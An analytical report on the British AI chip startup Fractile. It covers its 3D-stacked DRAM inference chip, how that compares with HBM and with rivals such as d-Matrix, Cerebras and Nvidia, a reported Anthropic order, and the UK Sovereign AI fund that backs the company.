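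Adding HBM stacks can raise bandwidth only so far, because each stack needs a place along the edge of the processor. Patel, Xie and Bennett explain that stacks can use only two of the four edges, since the processor needs the other two for its other connections. D-Matrix puts the practical limit for an HBM4 package at around 20 TB/s, a sixth of what the example model would need to reach 1,200 tokens a second on one chip. Fractile and d-Matrix both hope to exceed that limit by stacking DRAM and logic vertically, so that data can cross the whole face of the chip instead of its edges.

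## How is Fractile's chip meant to work, and what has been shown?

In a November 2026 LinkedIn post quoted by Evertiq, Fractile said it had developed "a uniquely close co-design of DRAM and logic stacked in 3D", with far higher bandwidth than HBM and enough capacity to run the largest models on very long texts. Phil Chambers of Balderton, one of Fractile's investors, said the company stacks the DRAM directly on top of the logic and also develops its own systems and software. Stanciuc says the DRAM is custom-made. Goodwin claims the chip could make inference up to 10 times faster.

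Fractile has given few technical details beyond this, but all designs of this type move data in broadly the same way.

### From a memory cell to the arithmetic units

A DRAM die contains hundreds of blocks called banks, each a grid of cells. To read from a bank, the memory opens one row. Every cell in the row releases its small charge onto a wire, where an amplifier detects whether the charge stood for a 0 or a 1 and then restores it. The bank sends out the part of the row that the processor needs, often a few dozen bytes.

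In HBM, those bits travel sideways across the memory die, down through the stack, along a layer of silicon wiring called an interposer, and into the edge of the processor. They then cross the processor to an arithmetic unit, which multiplies each weight by one of the numbers that represent the current token and adds up the results. In a 3D stack, the bank can sit directly above or below the arithmetic unit that uses its data, so the bits pass straight through the bond between the two dies and avoid most of the sideways travel.

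A die also has far more room for connections on its face than along its edges. On a square die measuring 25 mm on each side, with connections 36 micrometres apart, one row along an edge would hold about 700 connections, while the whole face would hold about 480,000. Engineers can place several rows near an edge, but the wires from the inner rows have to fit between the connections in the outer rows.

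The best-documented example of such a stack is Raptor, the chip that d-Matrix presented at the Hot Chips 2026 industry conference. According to ServeTheHome, Raptor's memory die has 768 working banks, each sending 256 bits at a time. That implies about 197,000 data lines, compared with 2,048 for an HBM4 stack. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* gives the top speed of an HBM4 line as 8 gigabits a second, or about 2 TB/s for the stack. Raptor's lines could run at a tenth of that speed and still carry about 20 TB/s, the figure d-Matrix's *Going Vertical* gives for one of its stacks.

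Short connections save energy too. Sending a bit involves charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. D-Matrix estimates that HBM4 uses 2.5 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, while Raptor's vertical connections use 0.37. The example model from the previous section, with 100 billion one-byte weights, requires the chip to read 100 GB, or 800 billion bits, for each token:

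energy per token = bits read × energy per bit

HBM: 800 billion × 2.5 to 5 picojoules = 2 to 4 joules

3D stack: 800 billion × 0.37 picojoules = 0.3 joules

At 1,200 tokens a second for one user, HBM would draw 2,400 to 4,800 watts just to supply the weights. The stack would draw about 355 watts. Batching narrows the difference per user, because everyone in the batch shares the energy spent reading the weights.

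These figures somewhat overstate the stack's advantage. D-Matrix's range for HBM includes energy used elsewhere on the chip, but its 0.37 picojoules for the stack covers only the connection between the dies. Both designs use further energy to open the rows and detect the charges. D-Matrix claims that Raptor needs 13.5 times less power than HBM for the same bandwidth, a ratio that comes from dividing the higher HBM figure of 5 picojoules by 0.37. With the lower figure of 2.5 picojoules, the advantage is about sevenfold.

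### From SRAM to stacked DRAM

Fractile's public plans originally relied on SRAM. In July 2024 Goodwin told Kahn that the company would combine memory and processing in one component. Groq already kept a model's weights in SRAM close to its arithmetic units, and Fractile meant to go further by doing the arithmetic inside the memory. XPU.pub's *Fractile Computes in Memory for AI Inference* described custom circuits that multiply and store numbers, but said the company was withholding details.

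In a design like this, the weights stay in place and the chip passes each token's numbers through them. Business Weekly's *AI chip design ‘babe’ Fractile thanks Cambridge for bouncing $15m birth* reported that the new circuits would carry out 99.99% of the operations needed for inference. Goodwin said that, based on simulations, the chip would run language models 100 times faster and 10 times more cheaply than Nvidia's GPUs. The company also aimed for 20 times the performance per watt of any existing AI hardware.

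In early 2025, Flaherty reported in *CEO interview* that Fractile was still developing in-memory computing with SRAM for data centres. Goodwin said that SRAM cells took up a good portion of the chip and that silicon had become much more expensive per square millimetre. He also said SRAM was "not scaling aggressively", meaning its cells no longer shrink much with each new manufacturing process. He saw this as a reason to avoid the newest and most expensive processes. It is also a reason to keep most of a model's weights in another kind of memory. For example, a pair of Corsair cards, D-Matrix's current SRAM product, has a bandwidth of about 300 TB/s but holds only about 4 GB, so the example model would need 25 pairs.

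Press reports still described an SRAM chip in May 2026, including Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy DRAM-less AI inference chips* early that month. On 13 May, The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) described a chip that multiplies numbers inside SRAM cells. It also reported a claim in recent investor materials of a 25-fold gain in speed at one-tenth of the cost. Fractile's statement, as quoted in Evertiq's *Fractile raises $220M to build next generation of inference hardware* (2026), did not name the type of memory the chip would use.

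By then Fractile was probably already working on DRAM. Fractile's *Semiconductor Test Engineer* (2026), a job advert dated 28 May, was for someone to develop tests for DRAM as well as SRAM, and for connections between dies. Fractile's *DRAM Product Engineer* (2026), posted on 28 July, called for a detailed understanding of how DRAM cells leak charge and fail. A company that buys finished memory chips needs that knowledge much less than one that is having its own made.

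It is harder to tell when the change began. Fractile's *Senior Processor Architect* (2026), dated 17 April, listed "advanced packaging options" among the emerging techniques that the new architect would evaluate. That could mean the company had not yet settled on a stack, or it could refer to later chips. The new design may keep some of the old one, since a logic die can do arithmetic inside its own SRAM while DRAM supplies the weights.

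| Date | Design | Claimed improvement | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Arithmetic inside memory | 100 times faster, 10 times cheaper | Simulations |
| May 2026 | Arithmetic inside SRAM, according to the press | 25 times faster at one-tenth of the cost | Simulations and small pieces of silicon |
| November 2026 | DRAM and logic in a 3D stack | Up to 10 times faster | Prototypes |

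The drop from 100 times to 10 may partly reflect faster competitors. XPU.pub gave Nvidia's H100 as the comparison for the 2024 claim. D-Matrix puts the memory bandwidth of HBM4 packages such as Nvidia's Rubin at around 20 TB/s, about six times the H100's. If speed rose in line with bandwidth, a chip 100 times as fast as an H100 would be about 17 times as fast as a Rubin. It isn't clear which GPU Goodwin had in mind in November, but even if it was Rubin, the claimed speedup has fallen by about 40%, from 17 times to 10.

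Goodwin's latest figure, ten times today's 40 tokens a second, also falls short of Fractile's May target of about 1,200. At 400 tokens a second, the 100-million-token task would take almost three days instead of one.

The more modest claim is easier to believe. In *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026), Satyam Srivastava, an engineer at d-Matrix, also claims that stacked DRAM provides ten times the bandwidth of HBM. But ten times the bandwidth produces answers ten times faster only if nothing else slows the chip down, and Chen's tests of existing GPUs showed that other factors often do.

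### What has Fractile built?

Fractile has made some test silicon. In early 2025 Goodwin said the company planned several test chips that year and would send one to the foundry the following month.

The 2025 test chips probably contained the SRAM circuits that Goodwin was describing at the time. Good results from those circuits would be little evidence that Fractile can bond DRAM to logic, keep it cool and read from it at full speed. It is unclear from public accounts whether any of the prototypes Fractile had by November 2026 includes a DRAM stack.

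Fractile seems to have been some way from a finished chip in spring 2026. *Senior Silicon Substrate & Packaging Manufacturing Engineer* (2026), a job advert it posted in April, was for somebody in Taiwan to take its products "from first silicon through high-volume production". First silicon is the first batch of working samples from the foundry. It had probably not arrived by May, since the test engineer Fractile advertised for that month would help to get it running.

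Nexithon Technologies noted in November that Fractile had not named a foundry or a packaging partner, though another Fractile job advert, *Staff Foundry Technical Manager*, refers to "our Taiwan-based foundry partners". Fractile's November statement did not name a DRAM supplier either. According to Nexithon Technologies, the chip has not reached the benchmark stage, so outsiders cannot compare its speed, power use or cost with those of a GPU.

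At the time of Fractile's 2024 funding round, eeNews Europe reported that the company had applied for patents on its key circuits and its approach to in-memory computing. Those applications date from the earlier design, and a patent does not prove that an invention works well enough to sell.

### Evidence from d-Matrix

D-Matrix has published much more about its stacked chip than Fractile has. D-Matrix tests each risky technology on a small chip before putting it into a product. Two earlier test chips led to Corsair, which entered full production in 2026, and a third, Pavehawk, has DRAM stacked underneath its logic. D-Matrix says Pavehawk met its targets for performance and power. Raptor, the full product, is due in 2027.

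Pavehawk is good evidence that the basic structure works, although the results come from the company selling it. The evidence for Raptor's speed is weaker. The technology site HotHardware pointed out that d-Matrix had not given a live demonstration. ServeTheHome wanted to hear more about the drawbacks, and wondered why larger companies such as Nvidia were not already stacking DRAM this way if it worked so well.

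Raptor also gives some idea of what Fractile may mean by "co-design". D-Matrix's memory die has 840 banks, including 72 spares. The other 768 are divided among 256 channels, so each channel has three banks, which together deliver 96 bytes at a time. But the arithmetic units need blocks of 128 bytes, and two reads per block would fetch 192 bytes and waste a third of the bandwidth.

D-Matrix solves this by using four reads to fill three blocks, since both come to 384 bytes. A company that designs both dies can change either one, so it has more freedom to make this kind of adjustment than a company that buys a standard memory chip. However, it also has to get more of the design right before the chip works.

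### Capacity and the links between chips

A Raptor card holds 32 GB, a sixth as much as a B200. HotHardware describes a stack with up to four layers of DRAM, but ServeTheHome's more detailed account attributes the 32 GB to a single layer. More layers would hold more data but be harder to cool and supply with power.

Large models therefore need many cards. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 GB at four bits each, which would fill 44 cards. D-Matrix plans to run the model on a rack of 72 cards with 2,304 GB of memory, leaving about 900 GB for the key-value cache. D-Matrix estimates that the cache for 64 users with very long contexts would take up slightly more than that, 935 GB.

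Splitting a model across so many cards makes communication between them a problem. D-Matrix is targeting 100 TB/s of memory bandwidth, apparently for each card, which is enough to read a card's entire memory 3,125 times a second. Yet it projects 785 tokens a second for each of 32 users on Kimi K3. If the rack processes all 32 users in one batch, that speed would use at most about a quarter of its memory bandwidth.

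Some of the remaining time goes on exchanging results between cards, which a fast memory stack does not speed up. When several chips together run a model with 80 layers, such as Llama 3 70B, a common way of dividing the work requires them to exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. At Fractile's target of 1,200 tokens a second, each token takes 0.83 milliseconds. That leaves 5.2 microseconds for each exchange and the calculations and memory reads that go with it.

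Fractile has not published the capacity of its stack or described how its chips will communicate. In its advert for the DRAM engineer, Fractile mentions a board that carries several accelerator chips and uses PCIe Gen6, a standard connection that can carry about 128 GB a second in each direction. That is about 1/800 of Raptor's target memory bandwidth. Fractile may have a faster link between its chips and use PCIe only to connect them to the rest of the computer.

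The advert for a test engineer also mentions LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM common in phones. It costs far less per gigabyte than SRAM but is much slower than a 3D stack. Fractile could use it for data that the chip doesn't need for every token, such as the caches of paused conversations. If so, the amount of memory in the stack would matter less, but the system would have to move the right data into the stack before the chip needed it.

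### Keeping the memory cool

DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot. ServeTheHome reports that Raptor's cells hold their data for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 milliseconds at 105°C, so the chip has to refresh them eight times as often. D-Matrix expects the extra refreshing to use only about 1.4% of the chip's bandwidth because of how it arranges the error-correction data. Heat also causes more random errors for the error correction to fix.

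D-Matrix says that liquid cooling can keep the DRAM below 100°C if the stack produces no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre. The cooling company Fabric8Labs (2025) says that GPU logic produces 1 to 2 watts per square millimetre and expects this to rise above 4. The logic in a stack like Raptor can therefore use only a quarter to a half as much power per unit area as GPU logic does today.

Raptor's bandwidth is 32.6 GB/s per square millimetre, so reaching 100 TB/s takes about 3,070 square millimetres of silicon, which can safely give off about 1,530 watts. Moving data through the vertical connections would use 296 watts, almost a fifth of that limit. D-Matrix hopes to make the connections use 20% less power by inverting some blocks of data so that fewer wires change voltage from one block to the next.

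The limit on power matters little for decode, which needs few calculations per byte, but much more for prefill, where a GPU can use all its arithmetic units at once. D-Matrix already promotes Corsair for use alongside Nvidia's GPUs, and a buyer of Fractile's chips may also want GPUs to process long prompts.

Fractile's chip could be harder to cool than d-Matrix's Raptor. Raptor's logic sits on top of its DRAM, while Balderton describes Fractile's DRAM as sitting on top of the logic. If the cooler is at the top, as it usually is, heat from Fractile's logic has to pass through the DRAM to reach it. The advantage is that electricity can reach the logic from below without going through the DRAM. However, Balderton may have been speaking loosely, and Fractile's adverts don't make the order of the layers clear.

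Imec, a Belgian research institute, has simulated an extreme version with four stacks of HBM, each twelve dies high, on top of a GPU. According to AI CERTs, the simulated temperature peaked at 141.7°C with ordinary liquid cooling and no other precautions. Fractile's stack should run cooler if it has fewer layers and its logic uses less power. Goodwin said in early 2025 that in-memory computing allowed dies that use little power for their area, so the company was at least thinking about heat before it announced the stack.

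### Bonding the dies and finding the memory

Every wafer of chips has some defects, and each defect costs more when two dies are stacked. If 95% of memory dies, 95% of logic dies and 95% of the bonds between them were good, only 86% of stacks made from untested dies would work, and many of the failed stacks would contain one good die. Testing before bonding helps, but a die can still fail during bonding or later, when it gets hot.

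D-Matrix included 72 spare banks to deal with such failures. A fault rate of 1% would affect about eight of the 840 banks. Without spares, each faulty bank would slow its channel, and the rest of the chip might have to wait for it. Raptor can replace a faulty bank with a spare anywhere on the die, so it can tolerate far more than eight faults. Its connections are also relatively far apart, at 36 micrometres, and d-Matrix describes the process used to make them as proven and high-yield.

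Fractile has not published its yield. In its April advert for a packaging engineer, it said that yield and the speed of increasing production would directly affect revenue and commitments to customers. The engineer would set the targets for assembly yield, so Fractile had not yet made the product in volume.

Avoiding HBM should spare Fractile from competing with Nvidia for a scarce component, as Stanciuc notes. But Fractile still needs a manufacturer for its custom DRAM, and it can't easily switch suppliers once it has designed its logic die to fit a particular memory die. Buyers of standard HBM can switch more easily because several manufacturers follow the same specification.

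A market for custom stacked memory is starting to develop. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes a Taiwanese company that designs DRAM to bond directly to processors and expects to ship its stacked products in 2027. It targets AI in devices outside data centres, and there is no sign that it supplies Fractile. Its timetable suggests that Fractile will be among the early customers for this kind of memory, whoever makes it, and early customers often have to help suppliers solve manufacturing problems.

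### Software

An AI developer writes a model in general-purpose code, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip. On a stacked chip, the compiler also has to choose which memory bank holds which data. An arithmetic unit can quickly read the bank directly above or below it, but data from a bank on the far side of the die has to travel sideways. If the compiler places the model's weights badly, some units sit idle while others wait for data, and the chip wastes much of the extra bandwidth.

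Goodwin argued in 2024 that Fractile's software could be simpler than CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, because much of CUDA exists to make GPUs do work they were not designed for. That may be true for a few popular models, but developers keep changing how models work, and Fractile will have to support each important change quickly to keep customers. Kahn noted that earlier AI chip startups had neglected their software and struggled to win developers away from Nvidia.

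Fractile has been building its software alongside the hardware. Nexithon Technologies reports that Fractile has published a compiler. In summer 2026 Fractile was still recruiting a manager for its compiler team, engineers for the software that runs models on the chip, and a specialist to write the driver that connects the chip to the Linux operating system.

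## Who would buy the chip, and what does it compete with?

Fractile's best-known prospective customer is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 19 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fractile had reached an initial agreement to sell Anthropic roughly $250 million of chips. According to Dina's account of the report, the chips would not be ready for use until 2027. Fractile intended to expand the contract later, but the companies had not set out how large it could grow. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and both companies declined to comment.

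Stanciuc reports that in November the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the discussions, described only Anthropic's interest in becoming an early customer. Both newspapers may have been describing the same arrangement, or the talks may have slowed. The Series C investors paid close to the price discussed in August, so whatever they learned about the deal in the meantime did not deter them.

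An "initial agreement" may be a letter of intent, in which a buyer states what it expects to purchase and either side can still withdraw, or a signed contract with conditions, such as a minimum speed that the chip must reach in tests. A firm order fixes the quantity, price and delivery date, and a buyer who cancels without good reason owes the seller money. Bloomberg's sources did not say which kind of agreement Fractile has. The chip is unfinished, so Anthropic had little reason to promise payment unconditionally.

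Anthropic has made much firmer promises to other suppliers, which it had to disclose before selling shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum payments at about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but it can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver. Fractile is unlikely to have won better terms than Microsoft, so even if the order were binding, it would probably have to deliver working chips to get paid.

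### How much is $250 million?

The $250 million Fractile deal is about 0.03% of Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure, which total $895.4 billion, according to Sean. That total includes cloud services and data-centre leases for years ahead, so a hardware purchase is a fairer comparison. The research group Epoch AI identified roughly $35 billion of debt for buying systems built around TPUs, Google's AI chips, for Anthropic's use. Those systems can draw more than one gigawatt of power. At the same price per watt, $250 million would buy a little over 7 megawatts of capacity, or 0.7% of a gigawatt.

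AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has a far larger agreement with Anthropic. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic will install up to two gigawatts of AMD's next GPUs. The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027, just before Fractile hopes to increase production.

The $250 million order is worth more than Fractile raised in its Series B, but it is small compared with the company's valuation, which rose by about $5.5 billion between May and August. Dina attributes that rise to the Anthropic deal. If that is right, investors were paying mainly for orders that Fractile had not yet won. At ten times annual sales, a $7 billion valuation would require sales of $700 million a year, or nearly three orders of this size.

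Anthropic's willingness to deal with such a young company is only modest evidence that the chip will work. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, likens Anthropic's purchasing to hedging and cites its $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, a computing startup then seven months old. A company that fears running short of chips can sensibly make small commitments to several unproven suppliers, expecting some to fail.

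### Anthropic's own chip

Anthropic may also become a competitor. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. A month later, the company confirmed that it would develop a chip. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) presents the plan as a response to a shortage of processors, which is also a good reason to buy from Fractile.

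According to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), Anthropic will design its custom chip alongside its future language models, probably for inference. An outside supplier can't easily match that, because it has to guess what future models will need or rely on what customers choose to share.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the American chip company Broadcom took nine months to design an inference chip called Jalapeño, using AI to automate some of the work. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is using its own models in the same way. Anthropic was still recruiting chip designers in August 2026. At OpenAI's pace, it could finish a design in mid-2027 but would then need many more months for samples, testing and volume production. If neither Fractile nor Anthropic is late,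 Fractile may have about a year to prove itself before Anthropic has its own chip.

### The competing chips

Most buyers will compare Fractile's chip with Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia has already tried to improve its position in fast inference. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, whose chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could keep using the technology. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation in September.

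The price is encouraging for Fractile's investors, because Nvidia probably would not have paid it if it thought GPUs alone were enough for every kind of inference. But Nvidia now has a second way to make fast inference hardware, as well as the customers, software and manufacturing contracts that a startup lacks.

Large technology companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are also designing chips for their own data centres (Li, 2026, *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond Nvidia*). Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips already run Claude. Both use HBM, so their bandwidth has much the same physical limits as that of GPUs, but they are improving quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's Trainium3 system had nearly four times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. Much of that gain came from putting 144 chips in each system instead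 of 64, while bandwidth per chip rose about 1.7-fold. Amazon was already developing Trainium4.

Cerebras makes one enormous chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other companies cut into many separate chips. Its current version has 44 GB of SRAM, nearly 200 times as much as the Groq chip described earlier, though the example model with 100 billion weights would still need three Cerebras chips. Cerebras has been selling systems since 2019. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it, a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. The following month OpenAI released a small coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second, close to Fractile's target of about 1,200. Fractile has a better opportunity with very large models and long texts, which are hard to fit in SRAM.

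Etched, another American startup, has specialised further than the others. It designed its chip, Sohu, to run only transformers, the type of model behind almost all chatbots. Leaving out the circuits that other models need makes room for more arithmetic units. But Sohu relies on HBM, and extra arithmetic units help little when the chip is waiting for data from memory. Sohu should therefore have its greatest advantage in processing prompts and serving large batches, and Fractile's chip in writing long answers quickly. Etched is also more exposed if AI developers move to a different type of model.

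OLIX and Fractile both have sites in London and Bristol, so they probably compete for engineers as well as customers. James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024 after starting a neurotechnology company. The Cabinet Office describes its product as a family of inference chips that work together like a production line, each handling one part of the process. The Cabinet Office doesn't identify the parts, but prefill and decode would be an obvious division because prefill mainly needs fast calculation and decode mainly needs fast memory. This approach could waste less hardware than a single chip that does everything. However, OLIX has to make several designs work, and passing data between the chips has to take less time than the division saves.

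OLIX raised $220 million in its Series A in early 2026 and at least $100 million more in July, when Sovereign AI also invested. The government's announcement did not give a launch date. D-Matrix, whose next chip most resembles Fractile's, already sells an earlier SRAM product.

The table compares Fractile's valuation with prices that private investors have paid for other startups.

| Company | Valuation | Date | Product on sale at the time? |
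|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | $6.9 billion | September 2025 | Yes |
| Etched | About $5 billion | January 2026 | No |
| Cerebras | About $23 billion | February 2026 | Yes |
| OLIX | More than $1 billion | July 2026 | No |
| Fractile | $7 billion | November 2026 | No |

Prices in this market change quickly, so the older figures are a poor guide to what those companies are worth now. Even so, investors valued Fractile slightly above Groq's valuation of fourteen months earlier, when Groq already had chips running in data centres. Nvidia's payment for Groq's technology probably explains part of their confidence.

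### What a new supplier has to overcome

A customer has to make its models run well on a new chip and adapt the software whenever the models change. Adding Fractile's chip would still take Anthropic effort, but the company is unusually well prepared because it has done similar work before. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic says that using several types lets it match each job to the most suitable hardware.

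Few other companies could do the same. Most businesses pay for a model's answers and leave the choice of hardware to the provider. Fractile can therefore build a business on a handful of large customers without persuading thousands of software developers to learn its system. But each of those customers could demand low prices, and losing one would badly damage the company.

Large buyers also need evidence that thousands of chips will run reliably for months, which a few laboratory prototypes cannot provide. For example, Kimi K3's weights would fill 44 of d-Matrix's cards. If each card had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that all 44 would keep working through the month would be only 64% (0.99⁴⁴). A provider can keep spare cards and move work when one fails, but this adds cost, and the supplier has to show that the recovery works.

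Manufacturing is another difficulty. Foundries commit their most advanced capacity long before production, and a startup with one modest order has little influence over who gets it. A shortage at the foundry, the DRAM manufacturer or the company that bonds the two dies would delay the whole chip.

Established suppliers can also help customers pay. AMD's agreement with Anthropic includes an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Forlini reports that Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, could provide up to $42 billion in financing. Epoch AI says Broadcom has also conditionally agreed to support much of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Fractile can't offer anything similar, because its entire November round was $720 million and it needs most of that for development and production.

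All this will take time, and competing chips will keep improving. Nvidia says its newer Rubin GPU has about 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the 16 TB/s that Ma and Patterson listed and 2.75 times the B200's 8 TB/s. If Fractile's claimed tenfold speedup is relative to the B200, it would be about 3.6-fold relative to Rubin, assuming speed rises in line with bandwidth. Further delay would leave Fractile competing with the generation after Rubin.

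### Will buyers want specialised chips?

The main argument for specialised inference chips is cost. SiliconANGLE notes that inference is often an AI provider's largest infrastructure expense, and that general-purpose chips often have more or less memory than a model needs. A specialised chip can devote more of its silicon and power to inference. Even a small saving per token adds up to a lot of money for a busy provider.

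Anthropic's spending only partly supports this argument. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of that, or 27%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Most of the rest went on research and development.

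But research also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the successful approaches more likely. Writing those attempts is ordinary decode, so a faster inference chip could shorten training. Fractile's potential market at Anthropic is therefore more than 27% of Anthropic's computing, though Anthropic has not published how much more.

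The Cabinet Office says the AI chip market could reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion. The McKinsey article it links to is about the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for phones and cars, so it doesn't support a forecast for AI chips alone. That forecast may still come true, because sales of AI chips have grown so fast.

General-purpose chips are more flexible than chips that can only do inference. A company with GPUs can serve customers during the day and train models at night, or move hardware to research when demand falls. TPUs and Trainium chips can also do both jobs. Their success is good evidence that large buyers will use alternatives to Nvidia, but weaker evidence that they will buy inference-only chips.

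Anthropic's existing contracts also favour general-purpose hardware. Sean reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, and Kahn says that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised whether or not it uses the capacity. Once Anthropic has to pay for that capacity, replacing it with Fractile's chips saves very little, even if they are cheaper to run. Fractile therefore needs to offer speeds that the existing hardware can't reach, or sell to Anthropic when it needs more capacity than it has already bought, as in 2026, when it was short of processors. If demand weakens, a small contract with a new supplier will be one of the easiest to drop.

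Chips that can both train and run models will probably keep most of the market for the next few years, because buyers have already committed so much money to them. Nvidia's deal with Groq and OpenAI's deal with Cerebras are good evidence that specialised hardware can still win valuable work where speed matters. But Nvidia, or AI companies that design their own chips, could take most of that work. Fractile could do well with only a small part of it. Sales of $700 million a year would be about 1% of what Anthropic alone is due to pay its suppliers in the year to September 2027.

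## How do Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank invest?

Sovereign AI usually buys small stakes in young companies. The British Business Bank is far larger and puts most of its venture money into funds that other people manage. When ministers announced the Fractile deal, Sovereign AI had been open for less than seven months, and the bank had been investing for twelve years.

### The origins and leadership of Sovereign AI

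Sovereign AI grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the prime minister launched in January 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the chancellor's spending review later that year set aside up to £500 million to create Sovereign AI. It opened on 16 April 2026 and announced its first investment the same day.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the fund's launch, but the government reorganised its departments a few months later. In September, *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty* (Giacomelli, 2026) discussed what should follow DSIT. The Cabinet Office is probably now in charge of the fund, since it has published the fund's investment announcements since August, often jointly with the business department.

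Official documents call Sovereign AI both a unit and a venture fund. Its job advert *Managing Partner* describes a unit with its own operating budget and lists a DSIT email address for applicants. This suggests that Sovereign AI is a team inside a government department, whereas the British Business Bank is a separate company. Sovereign AI's shares in Fractile still need a legal owner, which could be a minister or a company created to hold them. Fractile's next published list of shareholders should show which.

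The managing partner sets the investment strategy and oversees finding, evaluating and completing deals. Suzanne Ashman, a former venture capitalist, now has that job. James Wise, a venture capitalist, chairs the unit.

People who know the startup market well often have money or colleagues in it. Williamson (2026) reports in *Revealed* that leaked conflict-of-interest disclosures show Ashman still has an interest in companies she backed before joining, and stands to profit from three startups that Sovereign AI supports. Wise was a partner at the London venture firm Balderton when ministers appointed him, and Balderton also invested in Fractile's Series C. Neither fact is evidence of wrongdoing. The usual safeguard is to declare such interests and stay out of decisions they affect. The government's announcement did not say who decided on the Fractile investment, so outsiders cannot check whether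 anyone stood aside.

### How much money does it have?

Sovereign AI says on its website that the fund is worth £500 million, but not all of that seems to be for buying shares. The launch announcement, the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, mentions a £282 million offer of research and development support. If that comes out of the £500 million, at most £218 million was left for shares and everything else. The "hundreds of millions" that the Telegraph said Sovereign AI was putting into Fractile would then have used up nearly all of that £218 million.

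The October 2026 Budget added more money, though official figures differ on how much. HM Treasury promised an additional £60 million for direct investment in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported a further £60 million for the fund's procurement scheme, which buys new AI products for public services. On Budget day, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) still gave the fund's increase as £60 million.

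Less than a month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the increase at £140 million. The two sums of £60 million make £120 million. Adding the £18 million that the Budget gave to a chip design academy would bring the total to £138 million, or roughly £140 million, but the government has not published a breakdown and the academy may be unrelated. Sovereign AI's total budget is therefore between £560 million and £640 million, and it is not known how much of that can be spent on shares.

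### Choosing companies

A company needs a substantial connection with Britain to qualify. The Cabinet Office said in August that the startups Sovereign AI supports have their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff in the country. Fractile easily meets this test. A company seems to need only one of these connections, so a business that did most of its work abroad might still qualify.

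Sovereign AI's *Our mission* says the fund concentrates on a few sectors that could affect the world economy and where Britain has an advantage. One is computing infrastructure, including specialised chips. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), Wise said companies also "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success".

It is less clear how the fund chooses between companies that meet these criteria. It has published a scoring system for its grants. Under the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, an application must score at least four out of five on each criterion at the second stage. An investment committee then scores how well the proposal fits the fund's strategy and makes the final decision. According to the job advert for the managing partner, the fund will check companies "in line with market best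 practice" before it buys shares, but the advert doesn't specify who gives final approval or whether ministers can overrule the decision.

When the fund launched, some venture capitalists worried that it would be bureaucratic and slow. Publishing more about its decisions would not necessarily slow it down, since it could publish after a deal closed.

### Computing time, visas and contracts

Sovereign AI also offers things that a private investor cannot. The most valuable is probably free time on the AI Research Resource, the state-funded group of supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. A startup can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, enough to run about 114 GPUs continuously for a year.

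Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications for compute in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU hours in total. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so meeting all those requests would take the whole machine about 17 months. The fund doubled the amount available but still has to turn many applicants away.

In return for computing time, some of the startups at the launch gave Sovereign AI a right of first refusal on future investments, which generally means they must offer it the chance to invest before they accept someone else's money. In effect, the fund can get to know a company early and buy shares later if the work goes well.

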